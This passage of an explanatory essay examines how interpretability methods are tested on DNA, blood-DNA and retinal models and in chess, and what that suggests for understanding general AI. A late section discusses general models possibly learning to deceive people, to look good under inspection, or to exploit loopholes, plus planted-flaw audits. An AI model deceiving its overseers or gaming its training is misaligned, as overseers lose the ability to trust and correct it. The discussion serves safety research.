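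Similarity to a known sequence can be a valid clue, because related genes often have the same function. Such a model may satisfy a biologist who studies well-known gene families, and the 85% misleads only those who want to use the model on unfamiliar sequences. Holding out whole chromosomes only partly solves the problem, because members of a family can lie on different chromosomes. A stricter test groups sequences by similarity and keeps each group entirely in training or entirely in testing. Without such a test, a gain limited to familiar families, like the one MAPS made with more training data, can look like general progress.

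Interpretability can help show whether a model is recalling its training data or has learned a more general pattern, as the test with scrambled CRISPR spacers did for Evo 2's prophage feature. But that test covered only one feature. To measure the whole model's accuracy on unfamiliar DNA, researchers still have to test it on sequences without close relatives in the training data and compare it with a simple program that copies the answer from the most similar known sequence.

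## How can a finding be checked when no expert knows the answer?

Researchers usually recognise a shortcut because they know what a scanner's marker or a fold in the tissue looks like. When a model seems to have found a sign of disease that no expert has described, they have nothing to compare it with.

Naming features by matching them to existing labels makes new findings harder to check, because it works best for what biologists already know. A feature that responded to an undiscovered regulatory element would have a low F1 score for every label, as would one that responded to noise.

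Researchers can also mistake a new concept for a known one. Suppose a feature responds to an unknown kind of control element, and 70% of these elements lie in regions labelled "promoter", where the cell starts reading a gene. Researchers would probably call it an imperfect promoter feature and count the other 30% as errors, even though those cases could show that the feature represents something new.

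Matching features to measurements instead of labels helps a little. *Genome-Factory* can relate a feature to the results of an experiment, but only if someone has already thought to do that experiment.

### Four checks that need no answer key

Researchers can still test a finding that they cannot look up.

| Check | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts rediscover a known fact that others withheld from them | The method can find true things without a list of what to look for | Whether any particular new finding is true |
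| A simple model based on the finding predicts outcomes in an independent cohort | The signal exists outside the original group of patients | Whether it comes from the disease or from something that accompanies the disease in both groups |
| A laboratory intervention has the predicted effect | One thing causes the other in the system tested | Whether the same happens in patients |
| People learn to use the finding | Someone has put it into terms that others can apply | Whether it concerns biology, since people can also learn to spot an artefact |

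Checking whether a method can rediscover what experts already know tests the method rather than a new finding. Brixi and colleagues' search for features in Evo 2 was not such a test, because they started from the labels. In a blind version, organisers would hide 20 known kinds of DNA element from the analysts and ask them to list what the model has learned. If the analysts listed 30 items and 12 matched hidden elements, at least 40% of the list would be correct. This is a minimum because the other 18 items could be mistakes or discoveries.

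The organisers could also plant a decoy, such as a column of random numbers in a table of patient data. If the analysts reported the decoy as a sign of disease, their other findings would deserve less trust.

Few studies include a laboratory intervention. In one that did, Avsec and colleagues edited two binding sites in mouse cells to test a causal prediction that no existing label could have confirmed. Teaching a model's concepts to experts is even rarer in medicine, but researchers have tried it in chess, where grandmasters studied concepts taken from a chess program.

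### A signal for Alzheimer's disease inside Pleiades

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, reports an attempt at the second check. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, did the work with Prima Mente, which built and owns the Pleiades model, so both companies benefit from a positive result.

The test uses cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, which protect it from cutting enzymes. About 147 letters wrap around the core of each spool, and another 20 or so sit beside it. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that this is why the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 letters long. A fragment's length is therefore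 a clue to how the cell had packed its DNA. Fragmentomics, the study of such patterns, is already an active area of cancer research.

Prima Mente had blood data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The patients and the healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The samples contained over 30 billion fragments, and the researchers kept those from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. Pleiades turned each fragment into an embedding. A classifier combined the embeddings within each region, then combined the regions into one prediction per person.

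To find the signal, researchers at Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were worse at predicting which part of the genome it came from. These results show what information the embeddings contain, but not whether the classifier uses it. The researchers then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and the activity of all nine was strongly correlated with fragment length.

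The analysts had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier research linked it to Alzheimer's. The unexpected result counts in favour of the method, because analysts who find only what they expected may have biased their search towards it.

The evidence that the classifier relies on length is indirect. Gradients estimate the effect of a feature without removing it, and a feature can be correlated with length while responding to something else. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page written to promote its services, mentions that the team also ablated the main signals, but gives no results. A direct test would give the classifier only fragments of similar length, say 160 to 170 letters, and measure how much of its accuracy remained.

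When the researchers reduced the embeddings to three dimensions, they also found that the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The curve's sharpness stood out at certain lengths, including 147 and 167, which they take as a sign that the model represents those lengths with special precision. However, the study describes the bend at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so it is hard to say what the measurement means.

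The naming problem affected this study too. The researchers could recognise length because anyone can count the letters in a fragment. If the nine features had responded to something that nobody had thought to measure, the same analysis would have left them unnamed. The study proposes a new link between a familiar measurement and a disease, which is a smaller step than finding a new kind of measurement.

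### From 2,478 candidates to 11

The researchers then built a simple model based on this idea. They chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, and calculated each in 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person.

To choose among them, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the training group, picking people with replacement so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They ran the selection on each sample and kept the 11 measurements that it picked at least 90 times. A logistic regression then converted a weighted sum of these into a probability, so a person can follow the whole calculation.

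With so many candidates and so few people, some measurements will look useful by luck. If a measurement has nothing to do with the disease, its AUROC in a group of 40 patients and 41 controls will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.065. Roughly 2% of such useless measurements will score above 0.65 or below 0.35, or about 50 of the 2,478. Bootstrapping offers limited protection because all 100 samples come from the same 81 people, so a measurement that separates those people well by chance will tend to do so in most of the samples.

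The result therefore depends on people who played no part in the selection. The researchers used 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate study of memory and ageing also based in Oxford. For comparison, they applied the same selection process to measurements of methylation and to estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| What the classifier used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
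|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The 0.84 is the highest of six results on the same 25 people, so chance probably raised it a little. The 0.78 is the better figure to remember because it comes from testing the idea that the model produced.

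It is also unclear how much of Pleiades' performance the simple classifier retains. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of 0.82 for the full model in the original preprint, but that figure probably comes from different people. Comparing the two models requires testing both on the same patients.

### Why 25 people give such a wide interval

If the 25 consisted of 12 patients and 13 healthy people (a split assumed for illustration), the AUROC would be computed from 156 pairs, but these would not be independent, because each patient appears in 13 of them. If one patient's score dropped from the highest in the group to the lowest, all 13 of that patient's pairs would switch from correctly to incorrectly ranked, and the AUROC would fall by 0.08.

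Statisticians commonly estimate the uncertainty with a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ patients and n₀ healthy people, the standard error (SE) is given by

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ is the chance that two random patients both score higher than one random healthy person. Q₂ is the chance that one patient scores higher than two healthy people. These terms account for the fact that pairs sharing a person tend to be right or wrong together.

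For A = 0.78, Q₁ is 0.639, Q₂ is 0.684 and A² is 0.608. With 12 patients and 13 healthy people,

SE² = [0.172 + 11 × 0.031 + 12 × 0.075] / 156 = 0.0091,

so the standard error is 0.095. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.59 to 0.97, which is close to the interval that Goodfire reports. The same formula shows how large a test would have to be.

| People tested, half of them patients | Approximate 95% interval around 0.78 |
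|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59–0.97 |
| 100 | 0.69–0.87 |
| 200 | 0.72–0.84 |
| 400 | 0.73–0.83 |

The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of people tested, so halving it takes four times as many people. Getting within 0.05 of the true value would take about 330. A test on 25 people is too small to show whether the marker's AUROC is closer to 0.59, which would be of little use to a doctor, or 0.97, which would be excellent. The result does suggest that fragment length carries some signal, since the whole reported interval lies above 0.5.

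The data also leave open whether length is better than methylation. The interval for length runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79, so both could have a true AUROC of 0.70. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two classifiers are equal, and the better calculation is an interval for the difference between them. The formula gives methylation a standard error of 0.117. If the errors of the two classifiers were unrelated, the difference of 0.23 would have a standard error of

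√(0.095² + 0.117²) = 0.151

and an interval from −0.07 to 0.53, which includes zero.

The errors are probably somewhat correlated, because both classifiers scored the same people. That would narrow the interval, perhaps enough to exclude zero. The companies could settle this in a few minutes by bootstrapping the difference.

If the true difference is as large as 0.23, there would be an 80% chance of detecting it with about 80 people, again assuming unrelated errors. But first results are often too favourable, and a smaller difference, such as 0.70 versus 0.60, would take about 460 people to detect with the same probability.

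### Could sample handling explain the result?

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could be predictive because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with something else, and that only laboratory work can establish a mechanism. That other factor may be how the blood sample was handled before sequencing. If a sample stands too long, its white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA into the plasma.

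Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, measured how sample handling and extraction affect plasma DNA. In samples processed promptly by current standards, a median of 91.1% of the DNA was in short fragments, compared with 82.5% in archived samples. The 219 samples came from seven groups of patients at several sites, so handling may not explain the whole gap. Their comparison of seven extraction kits was better controlled because it used plasma from the same pool for every kit, and yield and fragment size still varied widely.

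Careful handling can prevent some of this. Markus and colleagues drew blood from 23 volunteers and found that fragment sizes in tubes with a preservative after 24 or 72 hours were similar to those in ordinary tubes processed within an hour. Without a preservative, timing seems to matter. *Pre‐analytical optimization of cell‐free DNA and extracellular vesicle‐derived DNA for mutation detection* reports that a 24-hour delay at room temperature raised the concentration of cell-free DNA. *The ctDNA Paradigm*, a 2026 review, reports that incomplete separation of the plasma can change fragmentation patterns. Laboratories have no single agreed procedure, since the 27 earlier studies compared in *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* led to partly contradictory recommendations.

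A handling difference between the two Oxford studies could not by itself produce an AUROC of 0.78, because longer fragments in every OPTIMA sample would affect patients and healthy people alike. Handling would have to differ between patients and healthy people, and in the same direction in both studies. This could happen if patients usually gave blood at a busy clinic while healthy volunteers gave it at a research centre with a laboratory next door. An independent cohort makes this kind of artefact less likely but does not rule it out. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors, for example, could rely on patients' positions at more than one hospital.

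As a precaution, the researchers replaced each measurement with its rank among all the regions in the same person, so lengthening fragments by the same amount everywhere would have no effect. But DNA from burst cells may raise the average length more in some regions than in others. In an invented example, region A has 100 natural fragments with an average length of 165 letters, and region B has 50 with an average of 160. If burst cells add ten fragments of 300 letters to each, the averages rise to about 177 in A and 183 in B, so B now ranks above A.

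| | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 165 | 177 |
| Region B | 160 | 183 |

Region B had the shorter fragments before and has the longer ones after, because the same contamination is a larger share of a smaller number. The ranks changed without any change in the person's health.

This example assumes that the sequencing method reads fragments of 300 letters. Markus and colleagues note that one common method leaves out fully intact DNA, so the largest pieces from burst cells may be missing from the data. Even then, differences between extraction kits would remain.

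Researchers could test for a handling effect directly by splitting fresh blood from healthy volunteers, processing half immediately and half after a day, and seeing whether the classifier's score changes. This small experiment would not need any patients. For existing samples, they could check whether the score predicts how long the blood stood before processing.

### Later evidence on fragment length and Alzheimer's

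Goodfire says that the markers are being validated experimentally and that a publication will follow. Neither company appears to have published the results by early October 2026. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades is part of SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 UK sites, but gives no findings from it. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, an ICML 2026 abstract on Pleiades, mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's.

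The closest outside support is a public dataset record, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which reports that an analysis of fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 older people. The record gives no accuracy figure, and it covers many fragment characteristics across the genome rather than the 11 measurements in the simple classifier, so it does not replicate the Pleiades result.

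Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026) have since published a related journal paper, *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*. They studied 1,576 people and found changes in fragment patterns in several kinds of disease. Their abstract describes a classifier for liver disease but none for Alzheimer's. The groups they used to predict survival are almost the same size as those in the dataset record, so the paper and the record probably share data and should not count as separate confirmations.

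These studies make the idea more plausible, but they also suggest that a classifier for Alzheimer's could be detecting general ill health. Fragment sizes change with age, and a 2025 review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, links fragmentation to tissue injury and inflammation, which accompany many diseases of old age.

Goodfire tested one alternative explanation, that its final classifier detects brain disease in general, by applying it to people with Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), no better than guessing, and Goodfire suggests that the classifier could help doctors tell Parkinson's from Alzheimer's. The interval is narrower than in the Alzheimer's test, which implies at least about 115 people, more than four times as many. The result makes a general sign of brain disease less likely, but it fits a handling artefact equally well, because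 a quirk in how the Oxford studies collected blood would not appear in a Parkinson's dataset from elsewhere. People with arthritis or heart disease whose blood was taken in the same clinics would make a more useful comparison.

Larger studies may also change the ranking of the three kinds of marker. LabMedica's *Blood Test for Early Alzheimer's Detection Could Help Slow Disease Progression* describes a rival test that uses methylation to detect DNA from dying brain cells, with plans to validate it on 775 samples collected over up to 12 years. The test uses a similar principle to the cell-type classifier that scored 0.54 on the 25 people. Qu, Li and Zhao (2026) report robust methylation markers across brain and other tissues in *MethConvTransformer*, although they too are assessing their own model.

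Cancer research gives an idea of how many people are needed to check a fragment-based test. *Early detection of multiple cancer types using multidimensional cell-free DNA fragmentomics* (2025) tested its method on an independent cohort of 677 people with cancer and 687 without, about 55 times as many people as in the OPTIMA test.

A new Alzheimer's marker would also have to add information that protein tests don't provide. The FDA cleared one such test, PrecivityAD2, in August 2026 for people aged 40 or over with cognitive symptoms (Thompson, 2026, *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40*). GEN reports that Pleiades' "success rate" rose from 89% to 97% when Prima Mente combined it with protein markers, but the article does not define the rate or give it for the proteins alone. If the proteins alone reached 96%, the DNA would add only one percentage point.

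### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are an easier case. Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network trained on photographs from over 280,000 patients could do it with an AUROC of 0.97.

Researchers can check the network's answers against patients' records, and hospitals do not usually photograph men and women with different cameras. Two of the difficulties in the Alzheimer's study therefore do not arise here. Researchers still have to find out which differences the network detects.

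Heatmaps explained little. Those from Google's network mostly highlighted the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the area of sharpest vision). These are the main structures in any retinal photograph, and a heatmap does not show how they differ between the sexes.

Korot and colleagues (2021), a team led from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, trained another network. It was right for 86.5% of photographs in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and for 78.6% at Moorfields. Its accuracy at the hospital was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the centre of the macula. This suggests that the network uses the fovea, though diseased eyes may differ in other ways.

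Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) at the University of Tübingen used a network that was partly interpretable by design. It scores each small patch of the photograph separately and then averages the scores, so each patch's contribution can be calculated exactly. The network did about as well as a standard one, which means that small local details are enough to predict sex. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted as evidence for "male" and patches from the macula as evidence for "female". The researchers still could not say which features of those patches mattered.

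Yamashita and colleagues (2020) measured features such as colour and the angles of blood vessels in retinal photographs of 112 young Japanese adults. A regression on these measurements predicted sex correctly for about 78% of them. A neural network had already shown that the photographs differ by sex, but the researchers identified some of the differences without looking inside the network.

### Counterfactual images

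A counterfactual image shows what a picture would have to look like for the model to change its answer. Lang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to retinal photographs and other medical images in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*.

Their method, StylEx, trains an image generator alongside the classifier that they want to explain. The generator learns to rebuild each photograph from a list of numbers, s, in such a way that the classifier gives the rebuilt version the same answer as the original. The researchers then change one number at a time. If G is the generator and f is the classifier's output, the effect of number k on one photograph is

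f(G(s + δₖ)) − f(G(s)),

where δₖ changes only that number. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a man's eye, and 75% after an increase in number 12. The effect is 0.35. StylEx picks the numbers with the largest effects over many photographs and displays the images before and after each change.

Counterfactual images can show how a region changes, which a heatmap leaves out. A heatmap might highlight the area around the optic disc, whereas a counterfactual image would show that area getting darker. Kim and colleagues used artificial tissue images for the same reason when they had pathologists name features.

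Lang and colleagues tried the method on eight tasks with three kinds of image and showed the results to a panel of experts from different fields. Many of the changes were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. This resembles the rediscovery check, except that the panel already knew these signs and might have been inclined to see them.

Other changes turned out to be confounders. One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from photographs of the outside of the eye, and it responded to eye makeup. Makeup does not affect the blood, but women are more likely than men to wear makeup and have less haemoglobin on average, so the classifier had probably learned a sign of sex. Anyone looking at the before and after images could understand the problem without knowing how the classifier worked.

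The panel also saw differences between men's and women's retinas that researchers had not described before. Lang and colleagues present these as hypotheses. A generator may change two features together because they usually occur together in its training photographs, and the classifier may respond to only one of them. The images are also generated, so any difference in them still has to be measured in real eyes.

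### Whether doctors could learn the difference

Delavari and colleagues (2023) took that step in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network to recognise sex from retinal photographs, studied visual explanations of its predictions and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes might differ. They then measured each proposed difference in photographs they had not used to form the hypotheses. Nine of the 14 held up, and five of those nine held up again in another new set of photographs.

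In men's eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because at the usual 5% threshold, 14 false hypotheses would produce fewer than one false positive on average in the first test, and any that occurred would probably fail the second. But four of the five confirmed differences describe the same thing, a more extensive set of visible vessels, so the study found about two separate differences.

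The Alzheimer's study had no second round of testing. The researchers selected 11 measurements using data from 81 people and tested them once on 25. Blood samples from people with a reliable diagnosis of Alzheimer's are scarce and expensive, unlike photographs from people whose sex is known.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. After training, the doctors improved significantly, so they had learned to see part of what the network detects.

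Some of the improvement might come from practice alone, since people can learn to sort photographs without being able to say what they are looking for. A comparison group that practised on photographs labelled "male" or "female", with no description of the vessels or the optic disc, would show how much the named differences helped. If that group did equally well, doctors could learn the skill from labelled examples without the explanation.

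## What these models can and cannot show about explaining more capable AI

The eye doctors in Delavari and colleagues' study learned part of a skill that a network had and they lacked. AI safety researchers want to know whether people can learn such skills from much stronger systems. They worry that if future general AI surpasses people at most tasks, nobody may be able to judge its work by checking the answers. They can practise on a smaller version of the problem with a model that is superhuman in its domain, meaning better than the best experts at one defined task.

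### Microscopes and Go programs

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an early form of the idea. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested using a network as a microscope. Developers would train it to predict data and give it no power to act, and people would study what it had learned before making their own decisions. In Olah's example, an ordinary user of Google Translate gets a translation, whereas a microscope would let a linguist see all the knowledge of language inside the network.

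According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves. This matters less in biology, where researchers often want the knowledge itself.

Olah also predicted how interpretability would change as models improve. He expected simple models to be easy to understand and larger ones to be harder, because they can't yet represent full concepts and rely on confused ones. Even stronger models would become easier to understand again, up to roughly human level. Beyond that, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien" to people. If he is right, today's methods should start to become less effective on models that outperform experts.

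Chess offers some evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to read many human chess concepts from the embeddings of Google DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. A more mundane explanation is that the deeper layers have to choose a move and may drop information they no longer need. The study also compares layers of one model, while Olah's prediction concerns models of different strengths.

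In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan (2021) set the much harder task of learning everything that the best Go program has learned about Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo. Someone who succeeded could predict how KataGo would respond to a new strategy without running it, and could write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's weights. Filan chose Go partly because the researcher would have to understand planning as well as pattern detectors.

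Many commenters on *Challenge* thought its goal was impossible. One pointed out that the program's knowledge might include a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no simpler description of the weights. Others proposed weaker goals, such as a system that correctly explains any move on request, or a one-year course that teaches professionals what the program has learned. These goals suit biology better, because a geneticist can use a reliable answer about one mutation without understanding all 40 billion of Evo 2's parameters.

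KataGo later turned out to have a serious weakness. By 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in more than 97% of games, mainly by luring it into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing that group. They found the weakness by playing against the program, so testing outcomes succeeded here, although anyone who had met Filan's challenge would already have known about the weakness.

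*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medicine, asking what people could learn about disease from "a radiographer that performs beyond human ability" (presumably software that reads scans, which is a radiologist's job). It argues that a model which outperforms human-designed tools probably represents something that people do not know. But a model could also do better by applying what people already know more consistently. A radiologist may know all five signs of a disease but weigh them differently late in a long shift. A model that weighed them the same way every time could outperform the radiologist using only those five signs.

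In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, calls scientific models an excellent testbed for new methods. He writes that many of them have "narrowly superhuman capabilities", and his main example of a scientific model is Evo 2. The tests of Evo 2 described earlier do not show that it has such capabilities.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The closest completed test comes from chess, where the program is clearly stronger than people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. All six researchers did the work at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero. One of them, Tom McGrath, had joined Goodfire by the time *PNAS* published the peer-reviewed version in March 2025.

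AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took its embeddings of positions on the line it preferred, z⁺, and on a worse line, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step along the two lines. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In an invented example, z⁺ is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and z⁻ is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 0.9 for the better line and 0.1 for the worse one, so it separates them using a single entry. A direction with few entries is more likely to stand for one idea.

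Such a search can produce many useless directions, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning another AI agent could learn it from example positions, and novel, meaning it contained information absent from human games. The surviving concepts had no names, and each was a set of chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions.

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held a world title, counting women's and blitz titles. They first solved positions unaided, then studied others with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new ones. All four scored higher after studying AlphaZero's moves.

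Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their study is preliminary and small. If studying had no effect and each player were equally likely to score higher or lower the second time, all four would still improve in one study out of 16. The players may also have improved because they got used to this kind of puzzle or because the later positions were easier. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions would show how much the concepts contributed.

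The researchers used filters to select concepts that another program could learn, so the study also provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does suggest that the very best players can learn some of it, which nobody had demonstrated before.

A medical version of the chess study would need different scoring. The chess study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable because AlphaZero plays far better than any grandmaster. A doctor who learned to agree with a model would also learn its shortcuts, so evaluators would have to score doctors against what happened to the patients.

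### Why success in biology might carry over

Researchers who study a language model can read the text that activates a feature, which makes it easy to accept a plausible name for the feature without testing it. Nobody can read raw DNA this way, so methods that succeed on Evo 2 have to work without a person's intuition about the input. Researchers may also lack that intuition when they study a very capable general system.

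Biological models may also contain concepts that no one has described. Most of the concepts in a language model's training text came from people, so researchers can usually name them. A general AI that surpassed scientists might use unnamed concepts, as a DNA model might now.

Biologists can also use experiments to settle disagreements about what a feature in Evo 2 represents, by editing the DNA of a living cell and seeing what happens. They can use the same experiments to score interpretability methods. If SAEs, attribution maps and a simple statistical analysis each produced 50 hypotheses, and a laboratory confirmed 20, 8 and 7 of them respectively, that would be a good reason to prefer SAEs for other models, even though an explanation of DNA doesn't directly help us understand a chatbot.

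It would also help if different networks learned similar features. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Ho says that unrelated networks tend to develop similar circuits. If this "universality" holds, experience with one model should make the next one easier to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues treat it as an open hypothesis because nearly all the research has concerned three families of image and text models. Evo 2 provides useful evidence because SAEs found features for exons and introns in it, even though its design differs from that of most language models.

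### Why it might not carry over

The most important difference between DNA models and general AI systems is that training does not reward a DNA model for misleading people. Evo 2's training rewards it for predicting the next letter of DNA, regardless of what people think of the prediction. Developers train general AI systems partly on whether people approve of their answers, which can reward an answer that looks right but isn't.

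In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells general models, considers it possible that such models will learn to deceive people. He argues that their behaviour would then be unreliable evidence, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. This is why he wants to study models' internals, but deception would also make them harder to interpret than biology models. Hubinger, describing Olah's views, similarly says that looking for faults inside a model should work as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the tools. He also quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors that developers who use interpretability as a training signal may teach a model to look good under inspection.

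A general model also does far more than a genomic one. Brixi and colleagues' SAE for Evo 2 has 32,768 features, while Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, about 900 times as many. Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, so these figures are only a rough guide to the difference between the models. Amodei thinks that even a small language model may contain a billion concepts. General systems can also pursue a task over many steps, whereas Sharkey and colleagues note that most interpretability research explains predictions at a single step. Researchers who explain how Evo 2 recognises an exon therefore get little practice in explaining a model's plan.

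No laboratory can test whether a chatbot's advice is honest in the way that it can test a binding site. Developers can partly make up for this lack of a natural experiment by planting a fault in a model, which gives them a known answer to check against. Amodei describes an exercise of this kind that Anthropic ran on its own technology. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

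Because of these differences, success with a DNA model would show that interpretability methods can find true and unfamiliar facts when training has not hidden them. It would be weak evidence that the methods could find something a general model's training had hidden.

### Would failure be a bad sign?

A DNA model does one task and hides nothing, but it may not be easier to explain than a general model in every important respect. Failing to explain a DNA model therefore would not prove that people cannot explain a general one.

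Features in language models are easier to name than those in genomic models, and researchers can often test whether a name fits in minutes by writing new sentences, while a test in cells may take months. Much of a genome is also under little pressure from natural selection, so it contains long stretches with few patterns to learn. Analysts could therefore fail to explain Evo 2 because people know too little biology, even if the interpretability tools work well.

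A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's tools are good enough for general AI, and that inadequate tools would pass a DNA test 30% of the time. The table shows how the test result should change the 50% estimate.

| Chance that adequate tools would pass the DNA test | Chance that the tools are adequate after a pass | Chance after a failure |
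|---|---|---|
| 95% (DNA is the easier case) | 76% | 7% |
| 60% (DNA is hard in its own way) | 67% | 36% |

A failure in the top row is nearly conclusive evidence against a tool, but a failure in the bottom row is only moderate evidence, because even good tools would often fail on DNA.

The reason for a failure is more informative than the failure itself. If analysts found features that clearly control Evo 2's predictions but couldn't say what they represent, they might simply lack the biological knowledge. If they couldn't find such features, or if ablating the ones they had named had no effect, the problem would be the tools, and there would be reason to doubt them on language models too. Failure in medical imaging would also be more worrying than failure in genomics, because doctors can look at the images that activate a feature.

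### Discoveries that people cannot follow

Carter, a computational biologist, expects AI systems to take over more of the work of science, including the choice of questions. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), he is concerned that their results may then use concepts that do not match any of ours. He separates this from the problem of seeing inside a network, and better tools might not solve it, since people might fail to understand even the finished result.

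His main example is chess, where players trust the strongest programs because they win, even when nobody can explain a move. He argues that science adds a further difficulty because a scientific theory can replace the terms people use to describe the world, while a chess program can't change how the pieces move. AI systems that communicate mainly with each other could develop new terms faster than people can learn them.

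Doctors widely prescribe lithium and the diabetes drug metformin, although scientists don't fully understand how either works. Carter, who uses metformin as an example himself, therefore goes too far when he writes that discoveries people cannot interpret "cannot be deployed". Doctors need more understanding when they have to adapt a finding to an unusual patient, and biologists need it to decide what to study next.

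He does not want to slow AI research. He proposes a "translation layer", software designed to explain AI discoveries to people, along with new places to store and question those discoveries. But a translation can be easy to follow and still wrong, as the written explanations in EVEE could be, so someone would still have to test whether it is faithful.

The grandmasters' improvement is slight evidence against the bleakest version of Carter's worry, because they apparently learned something from unnamed concepts after only a few hours with examples. However, Schut and colleagues had filtered out the concepts that were hard to teach, which are the ones Carter is worried about.

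### Could explaining a model make AI stronger?

A researcher who works out how a strong model solves a problem may be able to build a stronger one. Filan lists this as a drawback of meeting his challenge, because the winner might learn how to build a highly capable AI without deep learning. He asks anyone who learns how not to build it or tell the wider world. Sharkey and colleagues list several ordinary ways understanding could improve models, such as skipping unnecessary calculations, choosing better training data and combining what different models have learned.

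*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* concedes that interpretability probably speeds up AI progress. Olah argues that this harm comes with a benefit. If understanding a network helps people design better ones than automated trial and error can, progress will be faster, but developers will also know more about what they are building. If it doesn't help, it won't speed up progress, and developers can still use interpretability to look for faults. The weakness in this argument is that a company could use an insight to make its models faster and ignore what it reveals about safety.

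In medicine, a better model is usually the aim. The program that Kendiukhov extracted from scGPT, for example, would be welcome if it sorted blood cells more accurately than existing tools. Interpreting DNA models is riskier, because knowing what makes a virus more dangerous could help someone build one. A general lesson about network design, learned from a harmless model, would also be a serious concern if it made the most capable AI systems stronger. Researchers can reduce the risk from DNA models by choosing what to study and publish, but they can't easily tell in advance which design lessons will apply to other AI systems.

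### What would count as passing or failing

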